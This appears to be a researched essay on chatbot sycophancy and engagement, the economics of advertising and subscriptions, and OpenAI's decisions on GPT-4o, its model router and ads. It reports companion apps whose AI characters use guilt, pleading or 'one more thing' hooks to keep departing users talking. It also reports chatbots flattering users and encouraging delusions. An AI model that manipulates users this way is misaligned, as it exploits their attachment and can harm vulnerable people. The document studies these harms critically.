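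A chatbot can also appeal to people by being warm, without agreeing with them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the model's friendliness by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity or subtracting it. The five resulting versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, professed emotions and tried to build a relationship.

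In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet in weekly measurements, their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew faster over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", a pattern psychologists associate with dependence. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health.

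This is some of the best evidence that people's immediate preferences are a poor guide to their later ones. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. The evidence of harm is weaker, since 6 points of sadness is much less serious than addiction, and the overall rise came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The warmest version was also less appealing, and created less attachment, than a moderately warm one, so a company that cared only about engagement would have a reason to avoid maximum warmth.

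One result differed between the two trials. People in the American trial felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, while people in the British trial felt less understood. The cause may be the difference between flattery and friendliness, or simply that the trials used different models and questions. Researchers scheduled the conversations in both trials, so neither shows which chatbot people would have chosen to use more.

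### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two papers on emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 4,076 survey responses and automated classifiers run over more than 3 million conversations. Even among heavy users of voice mode, most rarely or never had emotional conversations. For a small group within the top tenth, signs such as seeking support or expressing affection appeared in at least half of their conversations. Only a minority of survey respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. The survey was a voluntary pop-up, so it may have missed people with strong feelings in either direction. It measured attitudes and the classifiers measured behaviour, but neither measured welfare over time.

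In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot rather than being assigned an amount of time, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

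The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. People who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores on the same measures. The adjustment helps, but it can't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

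The randomised part is more reassuring. The engaging voice raised average use to 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Its users still reported slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence than text users who spent the same amount of time, but the advantage shrank with heavier use. So a feature that increased engagement by about 40% did no obvious damage. One weakness is that this comparison holds time constant, even though the voice itself changed how much time people spent. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they note that the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have come from holidays or the season.

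### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

In the studies above, people liked the behaviour that might harm them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes a tactic that can increase engagement even if users don't like it. GPT-4o played the user on six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. In 200 conversations on each app, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to delay the user's departure. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

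Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. The audit doesn't show why the other apps behave differently. The cause could be deliberate design, training on engagement, or the many characters that users create on some of these apps.

The team then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion it had built. Each participant sent a farewell, received one of six replies and could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

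| Companion's reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| A refusal to let the user go, with a grab at their arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
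| A plea to stay, because the companion exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that engagement rose up to 14-fold, measured by the number of messages. Time rose at most about sixfold, or by some 80 seconds. Their analysis attributed the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, and none of it to enjoyment. They read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of these participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many had kept replying out of politeness.

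The backlash depended on the tactic. Pleading, complaining and refusing to let go all made people more inclined to quit, so a company that tracked retention might well remove them. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit, even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company worried about losing customers would have little reason to drop it. But losing 80 seconds to curiosity is a minor harm, and the ratings came from people reading about an invented app. The experiments measured behaviour and immediate reactions, so they can't show how months of such replies affect a lonely person.

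### Regret, and objections to protection

Evidence about what users prefer on reflection comes mostly from what they say afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depended on personal values. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe potential to do this received more thumbs-up than average. Yet some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

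Here users' immediate and considered preferences clearly diverged, though it is hard to say how often this happens. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they would have missed people who later regretted a message without ever mentioning it, as well as people who remained glad of the help.

Other users notice flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. One start-up founder deliberately proposed bad business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, and it didn't. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots or wrote instructions to make it more critical. But some people dealing with trauma or isolation wanted affirmation and said it helped them. The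 researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to flattery, so their sample doesn't show how common either group is.

The existence of both groups may help explain why test users returned more often to the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI's most vocal customers hated. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, the other group complained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. Such attachments are common on companion apps. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

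People who object to being protected have a reasonable case. An adult who has talked to a companion chatbot for two years knows more about its place in their life than a researcher who measures a stranger's reaction after eight messages. If most users of a warm chatbot come to no harm, making it colder for everyone takes something from many people to protect a few. But users' testimony isn't decisive, because the British trial suggests that attachment can grow while enjoyment declines, and a user who has become attached in this way might sincerely defend the product.

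A person's considered preference also depends on the alternatives available. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants valued having someone to talk to at any hour without judgement. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and many kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. One could not afford $200 for therapy, and another wished for a person to talk to but had nobody. People in this position may prefer a human listener to a chatbot, but a chatbot to nothing. The trials that compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one don't test whether such people would be better off without a chatbot, but they are relevant to a developer deciding what kind of chatbot to offer them.

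### Users in severe distress

Averages from these trials are of almost no use for assessing the worst harms. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, a trial with 1,364 participants would include about one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share of people at risk may be larger. Clinicians told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that constant validation is most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5% to 15% of the population.

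Most of what is known about severe harm therefore comes from individual cases. The two reporters and their colleagues found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but they show that the usual measures can be misleading. Some people whose delusions the chatbot encouraged used it for many hours every day, and they would have looked like OpenAI's most loyal customers in its usage figures.

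## How do advertising, subscriptions and usage fees change the value of more use?

Whether a heavy user is profitable depends on how the company charges, because that determines *r*, the revenue from each message in the profit formula. If *r* doesn't cover the cost of an extra message, the company has to recover the difference through a higher chance of renewal.

### The same 100 messages under three ways of charging

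Suppose a change to a chatbot leads each user to send 100 more messages a month, and each message costs 1 cent to answer. The 1-cent figure is invented.

| Way of charging | Revenue from the extra messages | Serving cost | Profit before any change in renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plan at $20 a month | $0 | $1 | −$1 |
| Advertising worth 1.5 cents a message | $1.50 | $1 | +$0.50 |
| Usage fee of 3 cents a message | $3 | $1 | +$2 |

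On the flat plan, the change is profitable only if it raises the chance of renewal by more than 5 percentage points, because 5% of $20 is $1. With advertising, the company earns 50 cents even if the change has no effect on renewal. The "one more thing" reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested drew more than three additional messages compared with a plain goodbye. At these prices, those messages would cost a flat-rate company about 3 cents per farewell and earn an advertising company nearly 2 cents.

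Usage fees give the largest margin on additional use, but the customer is usually a business that pays for every message. If a retailer's support bot takes twelve messages to solve a problem that needed four, the retailer pays three times as much and has a reason to look for another supplier. This pressure to keep conversations short is weaker when the business itself profits from long ones. A companion app that pays for a model by the message may want its users to keep talking, which also earns the model's developer more.

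Real plans mix these methods. ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, costs $8 a month and shows ads, so an extra message can bring in ad revenue as well as affect whether the customer renews. Subscriptions with usage limits also turn into something like usage fees for the heaviest customers. In November 2026 OpenAI corrected a billing mistake and told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on its GPT-6.2 Astra model. People who want to use the model heavily may now have to buy credits or a bigger plan, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Such limits cap how much the company can lose on a heavy user.

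### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI set out its rules for advertising in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users would always have a way to avoid ads. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

The first ads appeared on 9 February, in a test on logged-in American adults using the free tier or Go. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people who disliked the ads could upgrade to Plus or Pro, or stay on the free tier and accept fewer messages a day. The lower limit follows the arithmetic above, since a free user who refuses ads brings in no revenue per message.

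OpenAI said it would show no ads to people it believed were under 18, a restriction that a US Senate bill would make compulsory for chatbots. It also kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. This second rule weakens the link between advertising and the worst harm to users, because a long conversation about despair costs money to answer and earns nothing from ads. OpenAI therefore has only an indirect advertising reason to prolong it. Someone who comes back for comfort may ask about holidays the next day, and OpenAI can use past chats to choose ads.

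The value of more use also depends on how advertisers pay. OpenAI reported that by the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Under those terms, an hour of idle chat is worth much less than two questions from someone about to buy a mattress. If advertisers paid only for views, the hour of chat would be worth more.

The promise that ads don't influence answers has some technical support. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads and uses its own language model to nominate candidates. This should stop an advertiser from buying a favourable mention in an answer. But advertising could still influence answers more slowly, if a company chooses between versions of its chatbot partly by how much advertising revenue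 they bring in. OpenAI's promise about time spent offers limited protection against this, because a company can keep it and still aim for more daily users, as OpenAI did in an internal memo of October 2025.

OpenAI's ad business reached an annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $100 million in under two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and $1 billion by 31 August. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the time, so ads supplied roughly 4% of it before the holidays.

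These figures allow a rough check on the invented 1.5 cents. $2 billion a year spread over 1.2 billion weekly users is about 14 cents per user per month. If people still send around 100 messages a month, as they did in mid-2025, that is about 0.14 cents a message. The figure would be somewhat higher for people who see ads, since the average includes subscribers who don't. So advertising now probably covers the cost of a short answer from GPT-5.6 Luna (about 0.08 cents at published prices), but not one with long intermediate reasoning (about 1.3 cents).

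Advertising could make extra use of the free tier profitable. According to Axios, OpenAI told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it hopes to have 2.75 billion weekly users. If each user sent 100 messages a month, the 2030 forecast would work out at about 3 cents a message, which would more than cover the cost of nearly any extra use.

OpenAI seems to be well behind this plan. Even if ads had brought in $1 billion a year from the start of the test through August, $2 billion a year from September through November and $3 billion a year in December, the total for 2026 would be about $1.3 billion. A company that has promised investors twice that amount has a reason to show more ads, or to get the people who see them to use its product more.

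### Hitzig's resignation and Anthropic's promise

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who had worked for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports her argument, made in a New York Times essay, that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts. She said they had shared these things because they believed ChatGPT had no hidden agenda. She accepted that models are expensive to run and did not object to advertising as such.

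Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones. She compared the company to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then abandoned those promises. The Decoder added that a stock market listing, which it expected later in the year, would increase the pressure to grow fast.

She proposed three alternatives:

- Profits from one group of customers, such as businesses, could pay for free access for others.
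- An independent body could oversee the use of personal data, with the power to make binding decisions.
- A trust or cooperative could control users' data and have a legal duty to act in their interests.

The first proposal, cross-subsidy, looks affordable for now, because a rise of about 4% in OpenAI's other revenue would replace its advertising income. It would be much harder if advertising grew to anything like $100 billion, and a company that spends more than it earns may not want to give up either source. Cross-subsidy would also give the company a reason to ration free users' messages, since each one would cost money and bring in none. The other two proposals deal with the misuse of personal data, but a chatbot can flatter someone using only the current conversation.

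OpenAI argues that advertising pays for wider access. Its January principles say that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue and focuses in the long term on products people value enough to pay for. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These are the company's own measures from the first weeks of a small test, while Hitzig's prediction was about later years. OpenAI has since added new ad formats and ways to target ads, but its published rules have stayed largely the same. In August it still limited ads to the free tier and Go, although *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that the company had not ruled out extending them to other paid plans.

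Anthropic took the opposite position. Shortly before the test began, it ran Super Bowl adverts with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The adverts showed sales pitches interrupting people's private conversations with an AI, to make the point that advertising doesn't belong there. Altman replied that OpenAI would never run ads like those. According to AIChief, he also called Anthropic dishonest and said that it sold an expensive product to rich people, while more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States.

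If Altman's comparison is right, Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, because it has fewer free users to pay for. Its promise still means that messages bring in no advertising revenue, so extra use by a consumer on a flat plan earns it money only through renewals. But Anthropic still has an incentive to please subscribers, which a flattering answer can do as well as a useful one.

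### Who pays for the free tier

Advertising also changes what a company offers to people who never see an ad. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, work this out for a company with no competitors. Its customers differ in how much they value good answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company can't tell them apart. It offers a menu of plans and lets people choose. A customer who values quality at θ gets a benefit of

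**θ · q · (1 − δα) − T**

- *q* is the quality of the service, meaning how capable the model is, how long it reasons or how much the customer may use it.
- *α* is the amount of advertising, from 0 to 1.
- *δ* is the share of quality that the maximum amount of advertising destroys, for instance because people trust the answers less or tell the chatbot less about themselves.
- *T* is the price.

The company pays q²/2 to provide a service of quality q and earns λqα + b(α − α²/2) from advertising, where α is the amount of advertising. The first revenue term, scaled by λ, grows with quality because a better conversation gives more clues to what the customer might buy. The second, scaled by *b*, comes from showing ads regardless of quality, and each additional ad adds less to it.

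Putting ads in a cheaper plan can let a company charge more for its premium plan, because the ads make switching less attractive. Suppose a customer values the premium plan at $40 and the middle plan at $25, and the middle plan costs $8. The middle plan would leave her $17 better off, so the company can charge at most $23 for premium before she switches. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to her to $20 and its price falls to $6, switching would leave her only $14 better off, so the company can charge up to $26 for the same premium service.

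With subscriptions alone, this threat of switching leads the company to provide no useful service to the half of customers who value it least. They would pay little, and a decent cheap plan would force down the premium price. Advertising income can make some of these customers worth serving. The table below applies the formulas to the values in one of the paper's illustrations (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and b = 0.15), with customers ordered by how much they value quality.

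| Customers | Subscriptions alone | Subscriptions and ads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | No useful service | No useful service | No change |
| Next 25% | No useful service | Useful service with maximum ads | Gain |
| Next 17% | Ad-free service | More capable service with maximum ads | Gain |
| Next 18% | Ad-free service | Less capable service with some ads | Lose |
| Top 15% | Ad-free service | The same service at a higher price | Lose |

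The customer who values quality most pays about 5% more than before for the same plan. Customers as a group are about 17% worse off, even though 50% more people now have a useful service. The company gains more than customers lose, and Ji and colleagues prove that this holds for all values at which ad-supported and ad-free plans coexist.

OpenAI's plans resemble those in the model, with ads on the cheapest ones and none on Plus or Pro. That doesn't show that advertising has raised the price of Plus, because a subscriber who finds Plus too expensive can switch to Claude or Gemini rather than to the cheaper Go plan.

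### Why a moderate limit on ads can beat a ban

If the free tier depends on advertising, banning ads can take the service away from the people the ban was meant to protect. Without any limit, ads can make the cheap plans almost useless to everyone. Ji and colleagues show that a limit between these extremes is sometimes best for customers. In their numerical example, the maximum amount of advertising destroys 90% of the service's usefulness, and advertising revenue depends strongly on quality (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and b = 0.18).

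| Rule | Total benefit to customers |
|---|---|
| No limit on ads | 0.0316 |
| Ads limited to 78% of the maximum | 0.0490 |
| Complete ban | 0.0417 |

With the maximum amount of advertising, an ad-supported plan keeps 10% of its usefulness. With 78% of that amount, it keeps about 30%, and the company still earns enough from ads to offer it. Premium customers then have a cheap plan worth switching to, so the company has to offer them a better deal too. Banning ads improves the paid plans further, but it also ends the revenue that paid for serving the less keen half of customers.

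A badly chosen limit on ads can be worse than a ban. In the same example, limits well below 78% remove most of the money that funds the cheap plans, while the remaining ads still make the other plans worse. When some customers receive no useful service even with unlimited ads, as in the earlier illustration, a slight limit makes customers as a group worse off.

A regulator would therefore need to know how much ads reduce the value of answers. Nobody has measured this well, but a 90% reduction seems far too high for a labelled box below an answer. The example shows that a moderate limit can be best, but gives little reason to think that one is best for ChatGPT today. In this model, adopting such a limit would not raise a company's profit, since the company could already have chosen to show fewer ads. In practice, a company might adopt one if it feared losing users over time.

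### An ad now or a subscriber later

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* models a company that chooses, for each question from a free user, whether to include an ad in the answer. The user reads the answer or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival. As good experiences with ad-free answers accumulate, users become more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Repeated exposure to ads makes them more likely to leave, although it can also push some of them to pay for an ad-free plan.

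Both kinds of answer cost the same to produce, so the serving cost drops out of the comparison. The company should show an ad when

**a · R > β · (V₀ − V₁)**

- *a* is the chance that the user reads the answer with the ad.
- *R* is the advertising revenue if they do.
- *V₀* and *V₁* are the expected future profits from the user after an ad-free answer and after one with an ad.
- *β*, which is below 1, reduces the weight of profits that arrive later.

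Suppose an ad brings in 1.5 cents on average and makes the user 0.1 percentage points more likely to leave for good. If keeping that user is worth $20 in future profit, the ad costs the company 2 cents on average, so the company should leave it out. If the user is worth only $10, the ad costs 1 cent and is worth showing. Ads therefore make most sense for people who are unlikely ever to subscribe and don't much mind them. Competition favors ad-free answers because annoyed users can easily leave.

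In simulations, heavy advertising raised revenue at first but reduced the number of users and slowed subscription growth. Simulated companies that later switched to ad-free answers did not recover what they had lost. The direction of this result follows from the assumption that ads drive people away, so the simulations can't confirm that they do. OpenAI's early figures on trust and dismissals show no sign of such an effect, but the company has not published a comparison of retention with and without ads.

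The two models lead to similar advice about who should see ads, but for different reasons. In the model with a menu of plans, ads suit the people who value quality least, because they would pay little for a better plan. In the model of repeated questions, ads suit the people whose future business is worth least. The second model gives a company more reason to limit ads, because it accounts for both competitors and future business.

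### What changes if more use can harm the user

Neither model includes the kind of harm that sycophancy causes. Ji and colleagues treat higher quality as a benefit to everyone who receives it, and in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* every ad-free answer that someone reads counts as good experience. If users like flattery, a company in either model could raise its profit by flattering them more, and no loss to anyone would appear in the calculations.

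Suppose the 100 extra messages in the invented example come from making the chatbot more flattering, which causes 80 cents of expected harm per user per month. If the company pays for 10 cents of that harm, its costs leave out the other 70 cents.

| Situation | Company pays 10 cents of the harm | Company pays all 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plan, no effect on renewal | −$1.10 | −$1.80 |
| Flat plan, renewal up by 7 percentage points | +$0.30 | −$0.40 |
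| Advertising, no effect on renewal | +$0.40 | −$0.30 |

Advertising makes a chatbot's flattery profitable even when it doesn't make users more loyal. Under a flat-fee subscription without ads, flattery is profitable only if it persuades people to renew, which survey answers collected by Myra Cheng and colleagues suggest it might.

Adding harm to the menu model would reduce the gain from wider access, since some people whom advertising brings in might be better off without the service. The best limit on ads would also depend on the source of the harm. If advertising revenue leads the company to make its chatbot more flattering, a tighter limit would help. If heavy use is harmful in itself, a ban on ads would look better than it does in the current model, but only because it would protect people by leaving them with no useful service.

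In the model of repeated questions, flattery would raise advertising revenue now by making people more likely to read an answer, and would also make them more likely to subscribe later. A company could then have good commercial reasons to remove its ads and keep the flattery. Competition would not necessarily reduce flattery, because users who leave over annoying ads might also leave for a rival that agrees with them more. Concern for future profit would restrain the company only if harm from the flattery eventually led people to cancel or sue.

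## What happens when the safer product is less popular or costs more?

OpenAI has faced this situation several times since August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Its public statements record what it decided, but the evidence about its reasons is weaker because much of it comes from anonymous employees and leaked messages.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and said it was less sycophantic than earlier models. Outside testing gave some evidence that it was also safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology lab, which had earlier studied ChatGPT with OpenAI, found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

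Customers began complaining almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human". The software developer Simon Willison quoted another user, who relied on the old model for role-play and creative work. By Sunday, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI restored it for paying users only.

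The backlash is poor evidence that customers reject a safer chatbot, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also replaced the menu for choosing a model with a router, software that chose for the user. One customer quoted in Gizmodo's *It took just 24 hours of complaints* counted eight models that had disappeared overnight, including reasoning models they used for work. People who lost a reasoning model had good reason to be angry even if they had never wanted a warm chatbot. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the router also had faults at first, which OpenAI said it fixed.

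Altman said that people were more strongly attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that withdrawing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake. He did not say why only paying users would get GPT-4o back. One possible reason is that only they could cancel a subscription. The restriction also kept the more flattering model away from most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, though the people who paid to keep it were presumably among those most attached to it.

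### "Code Orange" and "Code Red"

In October 2025, OpenAI's managers declared a "Code Orange". They told staff that competition was intense and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to employees' accounts in the New York Times, which are summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. The managers responded by setting a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

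This is the most direct evidence that people running ChatGPT saw a conflict between safety and growth, but it doesn't show that they proposed removing any safeguard. Faster or more accurate answers can attract more daily users without making anyone less safe. The managers may also have been wrong about the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the time of Google's third-quarter results, so ChatGPT might have struggled that autumn even if its responses had been warmer.

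OpenAI's public announcements from around the same time are better documented. The company said it would relax some of its earlier restrictions, give ChatGPT more "personality" and allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. The erotica would reach only adults who ask for it, although some of them may become dependent on it. A warmer default personality raises a different problem because it reaches everyone, including people who first came for help with a spreadsheet and later began talking about their marriage.

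For its next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI let users choose a base style such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. It said it had taken account of people who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. This is a sensible response to the experiments in which only about half of participants preferred a flattering chatbot, because people who dislike warmth can turn it down. But a person who is losing touch with reality may well choose the warmest setting. The danger depends on whether the setting changes only the chatbot's tone or also makes it agree more readily. Outsiders could test this by giving the model the same mistaken claims at each setting.

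On Monday 1 December, Altman declared a "Code Red". In a memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal, he told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personalised, and on widening the range of questions it could answer. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, later described the declaration as a way to focus staff on one goal, and said the company had used it before.

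Under the memo, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. So it was willing to postpone a new source of revenue to make its product more popular. Gizmodo lists no safety project among the delays, but it mentions temporary transfers between teams, which could have slowed safety work without an announcement.

In February 2026 Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. By then OpenAI had released new models, added the warmth settings and changed which model answered most people's questions, so the recovery doesn't show that users had been missing a warmer chatbot.

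### The router and its removal

The router sent each request either to a fast, cheap model or to a slower reasoning model. On average it gave people more computing, though many customers suspected that OpenAI was using it to save money. Platformer remarked that platforms will push people towards the cheapest option whenever they can. Altman said that the use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Some people who had always picked a reasoning model by hand may have received weaker answers than before.

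Answers with long intermediate reasoning cost much more than others, so raising their share from 1% to 7% would increase the average cost per message from 0.09 to 0.16 cents, or by nearly 80%, at the published prices for GPT-5.6 Luna. This is only an illustration, since those prices date from 2026 and Altman's percentages may refer to users instead of messages.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free and Go users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model. OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

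An anonymous source gave WIRED a more specific reason for the rollback, saying the router had reduced daily active users. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and some people evidently didn't want to wait. The source's account is plausible and fits OpenAI's own statement, but *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's model router system for most users* (2025) attributes it to one person, and OpenAI has published no figures to confirm it.

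Cost and engagement both favoured removing the router. OpenAI was not yet showing ads, so a cheaper answer to a free user reduced its loss, and quicker answers may also have brought more people back. Outsiders therefore can't infer from the decision which reason mattered more.

Users may have been less safe as a result, because the router had also been sending messages with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them, and free and Go users lost this protection too. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

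That answer is relevant. A router protects only the people whose distress it detects, while a safer default model also protects those the router would miss. But a safer default is a poor reason to give up the router, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the router detects 70% of distressed messages and sends them to a model that answers 5% of them badly. The old default model answers 20% of distressed messages badly, and the new one 8%.

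| Arrangement | Distressed messages answered badly |
|---|---|
| Old default model with the router | 9.5% |
| New default model without the router | 8.0% |
| New default model with the router | 5.9% |

In this example, OpenAI could truthfully say that users were safer than before, even though removing the router had left them less safe than they could have been. The router would add nothing only if the new default model handled distress as well as the specialised models did. OpenAI's benchmarks would show whether it did if they compared these models directly and resembled real conversations with people in distress.

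OpenAI could probably have kept only the part of the router that handled distress at little cost. If one message in a thousand showed signs of distress, sending all of them to the more expensive model would raise the average serving cost of short answers by about 1.5%, and everyone else would still get a quick reply. OpenAI may have had technical reasons for removing both functions together, but neither the cost nor the waiting times that made the router unpopular seems a strong argument against keeping this one.

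### The retirement of GPT-4o

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this came to about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because most ChatGPT users were on the free tier and could not choose it. If one user in twelve paid, as in December 2026, 0.1% of all users would be 1.2% of those who could choose it. That is still a small minority, but many of them were extremely loyal. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the model's retirement, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

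Losing these customers would not have cost OpenAI much. If all 100,000 paid $20 a month and all cancelled, the company would lose $24 million a year, or about 0.2% of its 2025 revenue. Even with four times as many customers, the loss would be under 1%. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a popular product for safety.

OpenAI's stated reasons also had little to do with safety. When Altman brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, he said the company would look at usage to decide when to retire it. By that test, a model that encouraged delusions could have stayed indefinitely if enough subscribers kept using it. The timing suggests that the wrongful-death lawsuits may have given OpenAI a further reason to withdraw the model, but this is only an inference.

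Withdrawing a model can itself harm people who depend on it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, while others would be fine. Users had at most six weeks' warning of the date. After the first attempt to withdraw the model, Platformer had argued that companies should give people several months to move to another one, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A longer transition would have been kinder to users who were already attached, but it would also have given them time to become more attached.

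Some users tried to build replacements with GPT-4o itself, which OpenAI still sold to developers. They complained that GPT-5.2 had extra safeguards to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. The versions they built might lack these safeguards. Probably few people are affected, but they are likely to be among the users most attached to the model.

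### Paying people to read disturbing chats

Safety work also competes for money and staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published in December 2026, describes a tiny OpenAI team that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

In an August 2025 statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*, OpenAI said that it sent chats in which users planned to harm others to "a small team" that could ban accounts. The claim that reviewers can't keep up is based on the later reporting.

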